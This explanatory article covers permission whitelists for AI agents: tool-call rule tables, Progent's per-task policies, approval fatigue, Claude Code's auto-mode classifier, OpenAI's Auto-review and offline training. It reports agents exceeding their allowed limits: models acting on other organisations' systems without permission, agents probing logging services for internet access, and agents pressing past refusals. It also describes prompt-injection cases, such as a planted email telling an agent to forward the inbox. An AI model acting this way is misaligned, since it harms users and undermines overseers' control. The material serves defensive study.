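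Penalties also discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language-model agent could do another a favour at the possible expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of harmful favours, among requests designed as traps, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported errors caused by earlier edits seemed instead to help the agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

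### Do lists of permitted actions have the same problems?

A list of permitted actions restricts what the agent does and ignores what changes around it. If the family breaks 30 eggs, the robot has taken no forbidden action and isn't penalised, so the list gives it no reason to lock the kitchen. The list gives it no reason for offsetting either, because nothing compares the result with a world in which the robot stayed still. A program that checks motor commands doesn't have to recognise a vase or keep track of it when it's out of view, so a robot that starts to regard the floor as separate tiles gains no new permissions.

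An agent that keeps to its list can still cause harm after a delay or by acting through people. A robot allowed to open doors can let in wind that later breaks a vase, and one allowed to speak can persuade a child to break it.

A list of actions also depends more on context than a list of changes does, because a movement that is harmless in an empty room can be destructive beside a shelf. The list's author can attach a condition to each action, but then has to foresee when the action will do harm. Current guards for software agents address part of this problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that grants each use of a tool only the access it needs, and another that blocks actions that are hard to undo. With either guard, someone still has to judge what an action will do in context, and commands that are harmless individually can do damage together.

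## How do whitelists work for language-model agents that use software?

A language-model agent uses software by making tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as `send_email` with an address and a message. An ordinary program carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. Before running a call, that program can check it against a list of permissions.

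### Three calls by a coding agent

Suppose the owner of a website asks a coding agent to repair its login page. The project uses Git, a program that keeps a shared history of every change, and a "force push" can overwrite that history. The owner sets four rules:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| `git push --force` | Refuse |
| Read or edit a file in the project folder | Allow |
| Run the project's tests | Allow |
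| Anything else | Ask the owner |

The agent first proposes to edit `login.py`. The file is in the project folder, so the program allows the edit immediately. Next, the agent proposes `git push --force`. The program blocks the command and returns the reason, without prompting the owner. Finally, the agent proposes `pip install bcrypt`, which would download a package for storing passwords. None of the first three rules covers this command, so the program pauses and prompts the owner.

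The owner can answer "yes", "no" or "always allow". "Always allow" adds a row to the table, so the list grows from the owner's approvals. The new row might permit installing only this package, installing any package, or running any command that begins with `pip`. The owner will be asked again sooner if the row is narrow, but a broad row permits calls the owner has never considered. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also approve a type of action for the current session only (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*), so a hasty approval doesn't carry over to later sessions.

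The last row makes this table a whitelist because it sends any command that matches no rule to the owner. That includes `git push -f`, the short form of `git push --force`. If the default were "allow", the table would be a blacklist with one entry, and the agent could use the short form to overwrite the history.

Codex combines rules with a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, routine commands inside the sandbox run without review. The agent needs approval to edit files outside the permitted folders, make a network request that the sandbox blocks, or visit a new website.

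### Rules in software and rules in the prompt

The owner could instead write "never force-push" in the model's instructions (its prompt), but then the rule holds only as long as the model follows it. The model might misread the rule, or follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email (prompt injection). A software check gives the same answer whatever the model has read.

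*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measured how often agents break rules that nothing enforces. It attached 3,057 rules, such as asking before deleting a customer record, to 375 tasks in three business applications. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but 15.0% without breaking a rule. They completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when there was one rule, and 7.1% when there were five or more.

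Those percentages are out of date because agents have improved enormously, but the number of rules still matters. The tasks had about eight rules each, and an agent that follows each rule 94% of the time, independently of the others, follows all eight only 61% of the time. At 99% per rule, it still breaks at least one rule in about 8% of tasks.

These permissions also differ from the action masks and shields of reinforcement learning, which usually restrict an agent while it learns. A coding agent's model has normally finished training before the owner writes any rules. Refusing a call can change the agent's plan for the rest of the session, but it doesn't change the model, so the agent may propose the same call in a later session.

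The model may also keep trying to get past a refusal. OpenAI notes that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Anthropic returns each refusal with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, its program stops the agent and consults the user.

### Writing a new list for each task

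An email assistant needs permission to send messages if its user wants to write to Alice, but if the user only wants a summary of unread mail, that permission mainly helps an attacker. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model therefore writes a separate whitelist for each task and revises it as the work goes on.

Each Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can also specify whether, after a block, the agent stops, the user decides, or the agent receives an explanation and carries on.

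In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requires.

1. The policy model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It permits a search for that one email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The policy model proposes three more tools, for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages. This expands the list, so it needs approval.
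3. The agent learns that the account name is "alice", and the policy model limits Slack messages to that recipient. This narrows the list, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the policy model falls for it and proposes to permit sending email, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

A separate program decides whether a change expands the list. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

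A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that P′ permits and P does not. If no such call exists, the change is safe to apply. The list therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls everything the policy model writes. In the tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The agent and the policy model were both GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

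| How the list changes during the task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No list | 39.9% |
| It stays as first written | 2.5% |
| Every proposed change takes effect | 1.0% |
| Only narrowings take effect | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first list and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks with the 1.0% setting as with no list. On a second benchmark, ASB, attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little change in the number of tasks completed. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped those too.

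The headline figures of 1.0% and 3.9% come from runs that accepted every expansion, so the solver's guarantee prevented nothing. The result mainly shows that a language model can write a good list. The fixed list stopped most attacks before any update, which supports this interpretation. The benefit is smaller for models that resist attacks better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without a list and 0.5% with one.

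Conditions on arguments were important. A simpler defence chose which tools the agent could use for each task but ignored their arguments, so it had to permit all uses of a tool or none. It stopped fewer attacks than the defence with argument conditions, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

Even the shortest list that permits the task can allow harm. Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a shopping agent into favouring one product among several valid ones. The purchase is a permitted call, so Progent lets it through. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver stops this from happening silently, but a careless approval can still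 allow it.

### What routine approval does to the list

Zhang and colleagues' robot plans its questions so that it asks very few. A coding agent asks for approval whenever a call falls outside its list, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day for the user. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post reported 93%.

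A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when reviewing a whole piece of work. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands is stronger evidence of approval fatigue, where people stop reading individual requests.

An owner who carelessly chooses "always allow" instead of "yes" approves not just the current command but every later command that matches the new whitelist entry. Suppose one request in 100 would add a dangerous entry, and the owner chooses "always allow" for 97% of requests without reading them. After 200 requests, there is about an 86% chance that the whitelist contains at least one dangerous entry. The owner is unlikely to find it, because the program no longer requests approval for the commands it covers.

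Many users write broad entries. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (text commands that control a computer). Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as "any Python program". That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An interpreter rule permits almost as much as full shell access, since a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs.

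Some users turn off permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures suggest that a whitelist that grows from approvals tends towards permitting everything, though they don't measure how often harm followed.

### When permitted commands combine

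Two rows of the website owner's table can be unsafe in combination, even if each looks safe alone. One allows the agent to edit any file in the project folder, and the other allows it to run the project's tests, which are programs in that folder. The agent can therefore write a test that deletes the owner's photographs and then run it, and both calls match an "allow" row. Together, the two rows permit almost anything the owner's account can do, unless a sandbox limits the tests.

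Information can leak in the same way. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may posting text on a public website, but an agent that does the first and then the second can publish the file's contents. A rule that checks one call at a time may allow the post because it looks ordinary on its own. Shi and colleagues describe FIDES, a system that tracks confidentiality labels as data passes between calls. This would let it refuse the post, but someone has to label the data sources first.

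People approve entries one at a time, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list. Five exact commands can form 20 ordered pairs. If each of the five entries covers 100 commands, there are nearly 250,000 pairs, and nobody has considered most of them. If an entry is very broad, such as one that allows any Python program, the agent may not need to combine entries at all, because a single program can read the confidential file and post it.

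A guard that evaluates several steps together can catch some of this. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, since a command that is routine with a private destination can leak code when the destination is public.

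### Replacing questions with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode uses this classifier to handle most of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. A fixed whitelist is still applied first, and it allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, because the user can review and reverse them later. The classifier checks most other calls, including shell commands and web requests.

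Rules that the user has added normally take effect before the classifier sees a call, so an old "any Python program" entry would let the most dangerous calls bypass it. When auto mode starts, the program therefore suspends the entries it recognises as permitting arbitrary code, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such entries is incomplete. Because the list works as a blacklist of whitelist entries, any broad entry missing from it stays in force.

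The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't mislead the classifier, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. But if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

The full classifier missed 17% of real cases of overstepping but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

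Wrongly blocking a call does less harm here than letting through one that should be blocked. The classifier wrongly stops only 0.4% of ordinary calls, so an agent that makes 250 of them can expect one wrong refusal, and it can usually find another way to continue. Anthropic also reported that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. That doesn't show that the classifier caused the increase, since the people who adopted auto mode may already have been giving their agents more work.

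To measure harm in real use, Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours the classifier, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

OpenAI has a similar system, Auto-review, in which a second agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' systems against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no permission checks and never in auto mode.

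The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than the Claude results, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without their classifier, which left few for it to block. The comparison between companies is less fair, because the attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Some calls are too dangerous to allow based on a classifier's prediction of what the user wants, so Anthropic added "hard denies", a category of actions the classifier should never approve. These include sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants such an action has to run it personally or leave auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

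### Restrictions during training

Tool permissions protect people from a finished agent, but a model can also cause harm during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes several incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It announced this policy in October and restated it in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

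The models practise on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, according to the New Indian Express article *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. A model can therefore learn to search and browse without reaching anyone's real system. The article reports that Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models.

OpenAI had previously tried a short list of permitted connections. It cut most of the routes by which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some to services for measurement, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and in almost every one of these services they found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access. Permission to contact a logging service thus allowed whatever a capable agent could make that service do, much as permission to run Python allows whatever a Python program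 can do.

Other parts of OpenAI's approach also work like a whitelist. In the summer, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. By November, every research job that runs a model as an agent needed an approved safety justification, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains. Before a model produces output, the software running it checks with a central service whether the job may continue. If that service fails, all requests are blocked until it recovers. This rule already covered frontier research and was about to cover the rest.

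These restrictions resemble reinforcement learning with a limited action set more than tool permissions do, because they apply while the model learns. But an action mask removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, while an offline environment lets the model attempt a connection and is designed to block it. If the environment has a gap, training may reward the model for using it, as happened with the Atari blocker. OpenAI therefore uses its strongest models to search for gaps.

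OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought great cost and delays, and it plans to keep frontier training offline until it has adequate safeguards. Offline training doesn't determine what a model will do once it has a live connection, so a finished agent still needs its own permissions.
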